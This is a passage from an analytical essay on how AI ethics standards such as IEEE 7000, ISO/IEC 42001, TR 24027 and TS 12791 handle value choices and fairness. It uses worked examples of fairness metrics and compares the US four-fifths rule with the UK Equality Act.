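This avoidance has a respectable defence. In the 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Judges with different theories of equality, for example, may all find the same act of discrimination unlawful. They can leave their theories out of the judgment, which saves time and spares the losing side a defeat on its deepest beliefs.

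People with different ethical theories can support some of SC 42's text for different reasons. TR 24368 suggests telling people when an AI system has made a decision about them. A utilitarian may support this because it helps people to correct mistakes, a deontologist because people have a right to know, and a virtue ethicist because it is honest. If the committee turned the suggestion into a requirement, the three would agree on which companies had met it. Insisting that they settle their philosophical differences first would only delay a useful rule.

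But many of the devices produce the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase and disagree about the cases. Sunstein noted that constitutions often depend on this kind of agreement. A country can adopt a guarantee of free speech while its people disagree about what it protects, because courts will decide later. "Trustworthy" and "as appropriate" resemble such guarantees, but a standards committee has no court to interpret them. Whoever applies the phrase first, usually the company that sells or uses the system, decides what it means, and another company may decide differently.

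A committee can test whether its members agree on more than wording by giving them a real case before they approve the text. If they all agree on whether a particular hiring tool passes, they can leave their reasons unstated, but if half would pass it and half would fail it, they have agreed only on a word. That matters little in a document like ISO 26000, which may not be used for certification, but an auditor deciding whether to issue a certificate needs to know whether the tool passes.

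The defence also assumes that the people who agree are the people who have to live with the result. Sunstein wrote largely about judges, who hear the losing parties and can revise a rule in the next case. The pedestrian in front of the car's camera was never heard and may not know there was a question to settle.

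## Standards that prescribe a procedure and leave the value choice to the user

A process standard prescribes steps and records, such as consulting people and noting why one value outranked another, but not the properties of the finished product. It openly leaves the value choices to the companies that use it. When a committee leaves a phrase such as "as appropriate" undefined, companies also end up deciding what it means, but often without anyone noticing. IEEE 7000 prescribes a process for designing a single system, IEEE 7003 does something similar for bias, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a whole organisation manages AI.

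IEEE approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021. Sarah Spiekermann, the working group's vice-chair, writes in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022) that 77 people voted on it, with 93 per cent in favour, after the group had answered more than a thousand comments. By her account, the idea of leaving out a binding list of values was there from the start and was not a concession to win votes. The project built on value sensitive design, a research tradition in which designers ask the people a product affects what matters to them. ISO and IEC adopted the text in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, through their subcommittee for software and systems engineering rather than SC 42.

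### From an idea to a design

The work begins with a concept of operations, a description of what the system will do, where, and for whom. It should also cover suppliers, because a telemedicine company's cloud provider can leak patients' data even if the company is careful. The team also lists the stakeholders, including people who will never use the system. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a list of 20 stakeholders in its case study of an Austrian telemedicine start-up. The start-up planned to recommend highly rated specialists, so the list included young doctors who did not yet have the reputation for a good rating.

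The team and the stakeholders' representatives then answer three questions, which *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) traces to three ethical theories. The utilitarian question is which values the system would help or harm if many people used it. The virtue ethics question is what it would do to people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which of the team members' own principles the system affects and which of those they want society to preserve. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

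A specialist called a value lead helps the team sort the answers. Core values, such as privacy, are usually things people want for their own sake. Each one covers more specific qualities, such as "no unauthorised recording". The team consults the law and the philosophical literature to add qualities that the stakeholders missed.

After the core values are ranked, the team turns each quality into an ethical value requirement. For informed consent, the requirement might be that a lay person can find and understand the information at once. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software, so a shop whose app has a help button needs enough staff to answer the calls. For each technical requirement, engineers identify what could prevent the system from meeting it and choose a control against that threat. If health or another critical value is at stake, they also estimate the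 threat's likelihood and potential damage, and document the remaining risk. A numbered Value Register lets readers trace every control back to the value behind it.

### Who has the last word on the ranking

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by their importance to the organisation. The standard gives them seven criteria, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
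- The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their own principles.
- It respects any ethical principles it has already announced.
- It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

The stakeholders thus have to agree that the system is good, but they don't have to agree that the values are in the right order. Three of the criteria refer the leaders back to their own principles or plans, and the list has no rule for when the criteria conflict.

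The leaders can rank values largely as they choose, as long as the system complies with existing laws and rights. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had first read a list of ethical principles named privacy as the main issue. Others, who had visited the shop without reading the list, found that the customers cared most about getting help and would share their location to get it. Spiekermann and Winkler expect the law and human rights agreements to move privacy back up the ranking, at least far enough for the system to comply.

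In the telemedicine case, the researchers spread 14 groups of values on a table and discussed them with the chief executive. They advised him to put knowledge first and build a platform on which doctors could help each other with difficult diagnoses. He chose equality, which meant a lean help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist, whatever their insurance. Both choices are respectable, but they lead to different products, since the doctors' platform would have stored and shared far more patient data. In the same article, which predates the final standard, Spiekermann and Winkler recommended that executives should not impose a ranking by "brute force" or without the stakeholders' true consent, but the chief executive still had the final say.

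### Two companion devices

Suppose two companies each design a talking device that keeps older people company at home and detects falls. Winfield and Studley pointed out in 2023 that personal care robots in private homes had no regulatory oversight, although the same robots in a British care home would arguably come under the workplace safety regulator. The makers' own procedures therefore matter a good deal.

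Both makers follow IEEE 7000 and hear much the same from older people, their children and home helpers. The older people dread lying on the floor for hours, but they don't want a daughter to hear about every stumble. The question about character brings up another worry, that relatives will visit less once the device reassures them. Maker A ranks privacy first, and Maker B ranks alerts to relatives first. Their registers might contain these entries:

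| Entry | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Privacy | Prompt help from relatives |
| Quality | The user decides who learns of a fall | Relatives learn of every fall |
| Requirement | The device sends no alert without the user's permission | The device alerts a relative within two minutes of a fall |
| Threat | The user is unconscious and cannot give permission | A dropped book sets off an alert |
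| Control | Users can give permission in advance | A second sensor confirms the fall |
| Remaining risk | A user who gave no permission lies undiscovered | Relatives learn of falls that the user wanted to keep private |

In a hypothetical example, 100 users of each device fall once, and the sensors detect every fall. Eighty users can speak, and 50 of them want a relative to know. The other 20 cannot speak, and 12 of them have given permission in advance. Maker A's device sends 62 alerts, but none for the eight people who cannot call for help and had not given permission in advance. Maker B's device sends all 100 alerts, 38 of them without the user's permission for that alert. Eight of those 38 may save a life, and the other 30 override users who were able to say no.

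Maker B would still have to comply with data protection law, which might mean getting general consent when the user sets up the device. But IEEE 7000 does not determine whether leaving eight people without help is worse than overruling 30, so both makers can conform. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas explain that a company can claim conformity either to the standard's outcomes, such as a ranked set of values, or to its tasks, such as consulting stakeholders. They also quote IEEE's warning that conformity does not imply agreement "with any particular ethical principles or value system". A third maker that consulted no older people would not conform, even if it designed a better device.

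Good registers would show that Maker A knew some users might be left lying undiscovered and accepted that risk. If Maker B had consulted 15 relatives and only two older people, its register could show that too, giving the reader a reason to distrust the ranking. The registers would not show which device is better or whether the stated reasons were the real ones. For example, Maker B may have favoured relatives because they pay for the device.

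### What the case studies found

The published case studies suggest that the procedure reveals issues a company would otherwise miss. The telemedicine start-up's business plan contained 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Asking the three ethical questions produced 467 ideas about possible effects, 214 of them negative. Across three case studies, stakeholders identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development.

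Counts like these are weak evidence of better products. People who answer three long questions will produce more ideas than people who answer none, and many of the ideas may be trivial or overlap. The researchers also had ties to the standard, since Spiekermann helped to initiate it and Winkler belonged to the working group. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) reports that the telemedicine project ran from mid-2018 to early 2019, so the project tested the method before the standard's final text existed. The 2022 article describes a Viennese telemedicine start-up, apparently the same one, for which students of innovation management identified the values. The students may have imagined the concerns of doctors and patients well, but they were not a substitute for doctors and patients.

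A prediction that came true is more persuasive. The start-up planned to have doctors rate each other, and the participants warned that this could breed competition and distrust. The chief executive ignored the warning and spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate, before he dropped the ratings. This is a single case, told by the advisers who gave the warning, but it suggests that the questions can uncover a real problem even when the ranking does not solve it.

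UNICEF tried the method on Yoma, a digital platform for young people. Yoma's technical chief estimated that it changed 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system and said he would use it again. WU's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from Spiekermann's university, names BMW as another organisation that tested the standard successfully, but does not explain what counted as success. None of these cases includes a comparison between a product built with the standard and the same product built without it. Timing also matters. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler found that management was less willing to change course because the business purpose was already fixed.

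### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

SC 42's main process standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks by which the organisation pursues its aims. ISO has long published similar standards for quality and information security.

The organisation first defines which products and departments the management system covers. Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. The organisation sets objectives that fit the policy and, where practicable, makes them measurable. An annex suggests objectives, including fairness, privacy and safety, but it is not binding, so the organisation may choose others.

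The company then assesses risk. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and considers the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society. It separately assesses how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies, and uses the results in the risk assessment. To treat the risks, the company selects controls and compares them with a reference list of 38 controls in another annex. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each control on the reference list. It then monitors the system, audits itself, has management review the results and corrects any problems.

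ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed guidance on the impact assessment, including when to carry it out, who should be responsible for it and who should approve it. The documentation should describe the system's intended uses, its data, the people it affects, and the likely benefits and harms. The standard also recommends using thresholds to identify sensitive uses that need closer scrutiny, but leaves the organisation to set them. Because it contains only recommendations, a company can't be certified as conforming to it.

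Both makers of companion devices could also meet ISO/IEC 42001. Maker A might set an objective of sending no alert without permission, and Maker B an objective of alerting relatives to 99 per cent of falls within two minutes. Each could carry out a thorough impact assessment, find the harm its design causes, and judge that harm acceptable under its own criteria.

### What an auditor can and cannot fail

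An auditor from a certification body usually reads the documents first, then uses interviews and samples to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit every year. The auditor can fail a company that has no AI policy, has skipped the impact assessment for a system within the scope, has left out a reference control without explaining why, or has documented a control but not put it into practice.

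The auditor cannot fail a company for ranking its values wrongly. An auditor who thinks Maker B treats older people like children has no clause to cite, as long as Maker B has followed the procedure and its own policy. But if Maker B's policy had promised that "users always decide who is told", an alert sent without permission would violate it, and the auditor could object. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to keep their policies vague.

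Several large AI developers have obtained the certificate. In November 2024 Amazon Web Services announced one covering four of its services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several companies. Anthropic announced its own, issued by the audit firm Schellman, in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company had a working management system for the activities within its scope. It does not show that a model treats people fairly or refuses the right requests, nor does it establish compliance with the EU AI Act, for which European reviewers have found the ISO texts insufficient.

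The word "certified" makes this easy to misunderstand. ISO's definition of certification, which Winfield and Studley quote, covers written assurance about a "product, service or system", and here the system is the company's management, not its AI. Certificates can also apply to people. WU's *Value based Engineering Dissemination* records that work on spreading IEEE 7000's method led to a professional certification scheme at Austrian Standards, the national standards body. A buyer who sees that a companion device comes from a "certified" maker would need to ask what the certifier examined.

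### Whether a company can certify its own values

Critics can object that these standards let a company certify its own values. The company decides whom to consult, ranks the answers and sets the level of acceptable risk. An outsider then confirms that it followed the procedure, and customers take the certificate as approval of the result. Gornet makes a related criticism of AI standards in general, arguing that standards bodies avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts at a high level, so the standards repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make practical.

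In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler concede that nobody can reliably measure whether a finished product is ethical, because people perceive values differently. They propose to assess the engineers' effort instead, and call the register "the objective proof" of an honest intention to do good. A register can prove that people held meetings and wrote things down, but it can't prove that they meant well, because a company can also keep a meticulous record of a selfish decision.

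People can challenge a choice once someone has recorded it. After Volkswagen installed software that cheated emissions tests, it took months to find out who had made the decision, and when. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want the register to contain the names and signatures of the executives who endorsed the ranking, along with the stakeholders' disagreements. They add that the company should reconsider if nobody is willing to sign. If a standard leaves "as appropriate" undefined, nobody is known to have made the decision, so nobody can be asked to defend it. With a signed register, if one of Maker A's users died after a fall, the family could ask the person who signed why the company accepted that risk.

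But the family would first have to see the register. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend publishing a short statement of the company's chosen values, but intend the full register for project managers and auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to publish its statement of applicability, and lets it decide which interested parties may see the impact assessment. So the auditor can read the record but cannot reject the ranking, and the people with the strongest reasons to object may never see it. A court could order disclosure, but usually only after someone has been hurt, and a company that expects to be sued may write a less candid record.

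A committee could strengthen the reply without agreeing on any ranking by requiring companies to publish the order they chose and the risks they accepted. Buyers could then compare Maker A with Maker B before choosing a device. Companies would probably resist, since few would want to advertise that some of their customers may lie undiscovered.

### The values in the procedure

The IEEE 7000 committee made some value choices itself instead of leaving them all to the user. It took a moral position by including Immanuel Kant's criterion against using people merely as a means. For example, Spiekermann and Winkler would consider a service unethical if it existed mainly to profit from selling its customers' personal data. The criterion on the environment is also a moral position. Both criteria go further than the procedure's basic commitment to consulting people and accounting for choices.

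Some of these commitments are looser than they appear. Spiekermann and Winkler list five conditions that an organisation must meet, including an open project culture, enough time for ethical work and willingness to include many stakeholders. The standard's introduction, reprinted in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives the same five only as examples of policies that make the standard easier to apply. The standard also has an informative annex of "typical ethical values", although value leads are supposed to keep teams from relying on ready-made lists.

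The standard's vocabulary of core values and qualities draws on the work of the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's preferences and have a natural order. On this view, respect ranks above efficiency, because efficiency is good only for the sake of something else. The standard's seven ranking criteria do not include Scheler's order, so an engineer can follow the standard without accepting his theory. But the theory fits awkwardly with the procedure, because the standard leaves the ranking largely to the organisation's leaders, who could get it wrong if values have a true order.

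Like SC 42's ethics report, IEEE 7000 relies on three Western theories, as Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge. They reply that most traditions have an idea of a virtuous person, such as the *junzi* in Confucian ethics, and that the fourth question allows for local philosophies. This answers part of the objection. The fourth question can bring up values that the first three missed, but it does not change who is asked or who decides. A family that leaves such matters to its eldest member might find it strange for a company to interview the daughter, the grandson and the home helper separately and then settle the priorities itself.

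Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas think all standards carry values, but they still find IEEE 7000's flexibility useful. For European standards, they would add a baseline requiring companies to consider the values in the EU's founding treaty, such as human dignity and equality. A voting system, for example, would have to prioritize democracy, with the details depending on the context. A baseline would stop companies from leaving out values they find inconvenient. It would do less to settle a conflict like the one over the companion devices, because Maker A could appeal to the dignity of deciding for oneself and Maker B to the dignity of not being left on the floor.

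They also note that IEEE 7000 suits systems with a single purpose and takes no account of general-purpose AI. A team can visit the fashion shop or older person's home where a system will be used, but a general chatbot has no single place of use. Spiekermann and Winkler advise starting the analysis of generic technology, at the latest, when someone trains or adapts it for a known use. If Maker A built its device on a general language model, it would have to do the ethical analysis at that point, even though the model's developer would already have decided much of what the device will talk about.

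## How fairness is standardised

Under IEEE 7000, a company chooses which values to rank. A committee writing about fairness starts with the value already chosen, so it must define fairness or leave the definition to someone else. SC 42 has mostly written about bias instead, which is easier to define, and then about "unwanted bias", which requires someone to judge which bias is unwanted.

### From fairness to bias

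*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021), a Technical Report by SC 42, surveys the subject and defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment includes perceiving and predicting as well as deciding. The committee adopted this definition in its basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022.

Bias in this sense can be harmless or even necessary. SC 42 points out that a tool for sorting people or things needs bias, because without it the tool would give every case the same result. The committee's example is a university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications. This policy is biased but can be fair, as long as the choice of qualifications does not discriminate. Rejecting every candidate would be unbiased, but qualified candidates would find it unfair.

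The committee declines to define fairness because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". Two pages earlier, however, it comes close to defining fairness as treatment or an outcome that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. That description is debatable. In a town where most people believe women should not drive buses, a tool that rejects female drivers respects an established norm. The reference to unjust discrimination would presumably rule the tool out, but people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about what is unjust.

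The introduction to TR 24027 distinguishes "desired" bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from "unwanted bias", which is "not intended in the objectives". Whoever sets the objectives, normally the company, therefore decides which biases are unwanted. An employer that wants a young workforce could call a preference for applicants under 30 a desired bias. The employer might well be breaking the law, and SC 42 tells developers elsewhere to consider external requirements, but the distinction itself does not exclude such a preference.

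SC 42 has taken a position on a well-known political dispute about fairness, though only in an example and in a document without requirements. The document lists hiring systems that favour one gender as a negative effect of bias. Under positive effects, it lists a developer who makes a hiring system favour one gender to compensate for that gender's past underrepresentation in the job. Both systems favour one gender, so someone who thinks that fairness means the same rules for everyone would call both effects negative.

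National bodies have adopted or circulated the text with little visible argument. Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) is an identical adoption, and the country's biomedical and health committee is responsible for it. In a circular, the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) invited comments on the report by 29 November 2025. It warned that it would presume approval if it received none, so an expert who disagreed with SC 42 about gender in hiring but missed the deadline would have counted as agreeing.

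### Who decides which bias is unwanted

In October 2024 SC 42 published TS 12791, a Technical Specification, which can contain "shall" requirements. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), went to a vote that summer as 12791.2, ISO's numbering for a second ballot. The draft defines neither "fairness" nor "unwanted bias", though it uses the second term to define an "at-risk group" as people whom unwanted bias can harm. The original proposal, reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, a British database of standards, was for techniques that would be "agnostic of context, for example fairness". This is strange, since fairness is the main reason for treating bias in decisions on job or loan applications.

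Under the draft, an organisation must set tolerances for its system's errors before testing it, and justify them in writing. It then compares the results for different groups, including at-risk groups, and decides whether the differences are acceptable under its own criteria. If the system works less well for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decisions, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied, though the clause does not specify what happens if they are not.

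The committee has openly left the size of the tolerance to the organisation, but it is less open about what the tolerance measures. The criteria concern "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results. Suppose few people in one group are qualified for a job, and the tool correctly selects few of them. The tool is equally correct for both groups, so it passes, although someone who judges fairness by outcomes would object. The draft tells developers to consider how outcomes are distributed across groups when they choose the information a model uses, but it does not require an acceptance criterion for this. Its requirements therefore favour one idea of fairness without presenting it as a choice.

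The committee resolved two narrower points in the text. TR 24368 had left companies to settle the conflict between collecting little personal data and checking for discrimination. Under the draft of TS 12791, developers must label records by group if the group is identifiable from the available data, so that testers can compare data quality between groups. A lender may keep gender out of its model's training data but collect it separately for testing.

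The committee also changed its definition of "representative", the word that the Ada Lovelace Institute used to show how technical and moral senses mix. In December 2023, the draft's definition depended on whether the training data produced an "acceptable level" of correctness, according to *Operationalising AI bias standards*, slides by committee delegate Smith (2023). In the final draft, the committee defined the word by how closely a dataset matches the statistical properties of the population, and moved the phrase about acceptable correctness into the notes.

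IEEE's standard on the subject, IEEE 7003, began with the bolder aim of eliminating "negative bias", according to the project's 2017 description, which is reprinted in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). This included bias against groups "not necessarily protected explicitly by legislation", so obeying the law would not always have been enough. Under the standard published in December 2024, according to Gornet, a system's provider considers early on which biases are wanted and which are unwanted.

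The provider records its decisions in a "bias profile", which covers the system's whole life cycle. It must also identify the people the system may affect, document where the data came from and how well they represent those people, assess the risks, and evaluate the finished system for bias. For a tool that selects bus drivers, an invented profile might contain these entries:

| Subject | Entry |
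|---|---|
| Wanted bias | The tool prefers applicants with a clean driving record |
| Unwanted bias | The tool prefers applicants without career breaks, which disadvantages carers |
| People affected | Applicants, current drivers and passengers |
| Data | Ten years of hiring decisions, in which 8 per cent of the people hired were women |
| Evaluation | The tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified men and 74 per cent of qualified women; the company tolerates a gap of 5 points, so it must adjust the tool |

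Another bus company might follow the same steps and list the preference for unbroken careers as wanted, arguing that it predicts reliability. Like the value register under IEEE 7000, the profile would record this choice, but a rejected carer might never see it.

### Four measures and one hiring tool

TR 24027 also collects mathematical measures of fairness from research. They start from a table of four counts, called a confusion matrix. For a hiring tool, these are the qualified applicants it accepts and rejects, and the unqualified applicants it accepts and rejects.

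Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the rest. It therefore accepts 45 people from group A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 from group B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified).

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
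|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 24% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Share of qualified and share of unqualified applicants accepted | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of accepted applicants who are qualified (precision) | 89% | 67% | No |

The vendor can call this tool fair because a qualified person has the same chance of being accepted in either group. Under the four-fifths rule it looks discriminatory, since group B's selection rate is only 53 per cent of group A's. A manager may also notice that one in nine of the people accepted from group A is unqualified, compared with one in three from group B, and may come to distrust everyone from group B, including the 16 who can do the job.

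Gornet lists predictive parity among the measures in TR 24027, where the heading is "predictive equality". Researchers usually use that name for accepting unqualified applicants at the same rate across groups, which is one half of equalised odds. People who argue about fairness measures should therefore check that they define them the same way.

The vendor could try to repair the tool by having it accept only two unqualified people from group B instead of eight. Then 16 of the 18 people accepted from group B would be qualified, or 89 per cent, as in group A. The tool would satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity. But it would fail equalised odds, because an unqualified applicant would have a 10 per cent chance of being accepted in group A and a 2.5 per cent chance in group B. The ratio of the selection rates would also fall to 40 per cent.

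To reach a ratio of 80 per cent without accepting fewer people from group A, the tool would have to accept 36 from group B. Only 20 people in group B are qualified, so at least 16 of those accepted would be unqualified, and precision in the group would drop to at most 56 per cent. The vendor could instead accept only 30 people from group A, but it would then turn away at least ten qualified people whom the tool had accepted.

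Better engineering can reduce these conflicts but rarely removes them. Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. Then

precision = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups. If *p*, the share of qualified people, differs between the groups, precision must then differ too, so the tool cannot also satisfy predictive parity. The only exceptions are tools that accept no qualified people or no unqualified people. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this impossibility result in 2017.

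Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds in a similar way. The tool accepts a share of applicants equal to *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*. If *p* differs between the groups, this share can be the same in both only if *t* equals *f*. The tool would then accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it would be no better than random selection at identifying qualified applicants.

The best-known dispute over how to measure fairness concerned COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people as high-risk far more often than white people. The company behind it replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Gornet cites the case as evidence that a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.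 A committee that wrote either measure into a standard would have decided the dispute in favour of one side.

Three of the four measures also depend on who counts as qualified. SC 42 warns that a tool favouring years of continuous service disadvantages carers returning to work. If the employer defines "qualified" as having ten years of continuous service, the tool can satisfy equalised odds and still reject these carers. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores qualifications, which is also the main complaint against it.

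When there are more than two groups, there is also a choice of how to compare them. For face recognition, NIST has set out some measures that compare the best and worst groups and others that use an average. If a system's error rates for four groups are 1, 1, 1 and 9 per cent, the average is 3 per cent, the same as if every group had an error rate of 3 per cent. Like overall accuracy, the average can hide one group's high error rate. Comparing the best and worst groups reveals it, but Gornet notes that small changes in the test can then change the result a great deal.

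### A survey of 42 standards

Gornet examined how far standards had got with such choices. She took three aspects of fairness from ethics charters: avoiding bias, making systems accessible to everyone, and letting affected people participate in their design. To find technical documents on AI that covered at least one of them, she searched the AI Standards Hub and the websites of SC 42 and JTC 21, and added six she already knew of. This produced 42 documents, published or in preparation, as of March 2025. She labelled each by its content and by how important fairness was in it. For documents she could not open, including TS 12791, she relied on previews and descriptions.

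Bias was by far the most common aspect of fairness. Among the standards devoted to fairness, the only one mainly about accessibility was a British document on designing inclusive standards, which is not specific to AI. Almost half of the 42 standards prescribed action, but their requirements were broad and more often concerned company governance than system design.

The search method partly explains why bias dominates. Half of the documents came from the database's "bias and discrimination" category, so the search was more likely to miss a standard on accessible design without that label. But the pattern is plausible for other reasons. Computer scientists have studied bias for years and know how to measure it, but few have training in accessibility or participation. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to examine their data for bias, and the Commission has asked for standards on that.

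Gornet found no standard that set a threshold for a fairness measure. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes three steps in India's telecommunications standard on AI fairness: a questionnaire about the risk of bias, thresholds for identifying unfair bias, and testing. The thresholds help developers "set benchmarks for testing", which suggests that developers, rather than the standard, choose the numbers, much as they do under TS 12791.

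### Whether a standard should set a limit

Gornet welcomes the absence of thresholds. She calls a standard with a fairness threshold potentially "extremely dangerous", because companies would do the bare minimum and progress would slow. A vendor that reached the threshold could claim to be "fair enough". In her view, a threshold would also officially define how much discrimination is tolerable, which only lawmakers and judges have the authority to do.

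Yet she also criticises existing standards because companies can follow them without changing what they do. Companies document the risks and check some basic steps, and nobody can show that they have failed to comply. Other experts she cites want quantitative standards for specific tasks.

The argument about the bare minimum is a prediction about how companies behave, which a survey of documents cannot test. Suppose that without a threshold, half of all vendors sell tools with a selection ratio of 90 per cent and the other half sell tools with a ratio of 50 per cent. An 80 per cent minimum might lead the first half to drop by ten points, but it would force the second half to improve by 30. If nearly all vendors were already at 90 per cent, the minimum could do more harm than good. Her objection about authority is stronger because it does not depend on how companies behave, though it is weaker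 against a threshold that is only a warning sign.

Other doubts come from people who work on standards. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) examined whether international standards could make large language models fairer. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people in government and business who use them, and people at rival organisations. They chose the interviewees for variety, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

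Most interviewees agreed that standards could help somewhat. Many doubted that standards bodies were equipped for value-laden questions, because members have to present their disagreements as technical ones. One said that with fairness you have to ask "under which circumstances?" and that standards bodies have little experience with its social side. By this account, committees focus on what counts as proper procedure and avoid the ethical question. More optimistic interviewees thought the bodies could give technical guidance as long as they did not prescribe an ethical position. TS 12791 attempts this, but it relies on functional correctness, which shows how easily technical guidance can contain an ethical position anyway.

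Participation also affects whose idea of fairness prevails. Interviewees reported that members from poorer countries often abstained because they took less part in the work. Efforts to include more people had a drawback, since newcomers sometimes reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed. On a subject like fairness, this may mean that the earlier agreement depended on who was taking part.

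### The four-fifths rule in American and British law

One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard based on the American four-fifths rule would be illegal under UK equality laws. The interviewee named no statute, and the claim is only partly right.

The rule comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. They can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one if the numbers are small. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can still defend the test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

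The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. Under section 19, a rule that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 19 does not prohibit comparing selection rates, and claimants often use such statistics. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain why fewer people from their group passed a test.

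A tool that selects women at 85 per cent of the rate for men passes the American 80 per cent rule of thumb, but a British tribunal could still find that it puts women at a particular disadvantage and require the employer to justify it. A standard that treated 80 per cent as proof of fairness would therefore mislead British employers, though following it would not in itself be illegal.

The interviewee's claim is most convincing if companies have to reach the ratio by any available means. Suppose group A is men, group B is women, and the vendor adds points to every woman's score. In Britain this would normally be direct sex discrimination, which an employer cannot justify. Section 159 allows an employer to prefer someone from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only over an equally qualified rival, and not as a general policy. But American law has also prohibited employers since 1991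 from adjusting test scores, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. In either country, the employer could lawfully raise the ratio by dropping a requirement that the job does not need, such as ten years of continuous service.

The American guidelines are a precedent for using a number to start an inquiry without deciding its result. A committee could require companies to calculate the ratio, investigate if it falls below 80 per cent, and publish their explanation. The tool in the worked example would trigger an investigation even though it satisfies equalised odds. The vendor could answer that fewer people in group B were qualified, and would then have to defend its definition of "qualified". An auditor could check compliance without certifying any company as fair enough. The committee would still have to choose which ratio to calculate, but the choice would matter less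 because no company would pass or fail on it alone.

### Language models

All four measures only apply to tools that sort people. Suppose a chatbot writes references for 100 men and 100 women with identical records, and more often calls the men "brilliant" and the women "caring". It has not accepted or rejected anyone, and no reference is the correct one, so there are no errors to compare. A tester can count the words, but must then judge whether "caring" harms a woman, which may depend on whether she is applying to be a surgeon or a nurse.

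Roberts and Ziosi identify further difficulties. Language models absorb stereotypes from internet text, and companies that build products on those models inherit them. Developers update models often, while an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Interviewees also reported that some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work.

The existing standards fit such systems poorly. TS 12791 covers only classification and regression, meaning tools that sort cases into categories or predict a number. Its final draft includes one sentence on generative AI, which recommends changing the demographic details in a prompt to see whether the answer changes, and names public benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. BBQ focuses on stereotypes in the English-speaking United States, so a developer in India who relied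 on it might overlook caste. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, 2025) proposes extending India's telecommunications standard, which mainly covers data in tables, to images, free text and language models.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should standardise established practices at a high level and leave detailed tests to faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons. This would probably produce better tests more quickly. It would not settle the value question, because someone at the consortium would still have to decide which answers count as stereotypes. The consortium's members may also be less varied than the countries in SC 42.

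### Sector standards and the European draft

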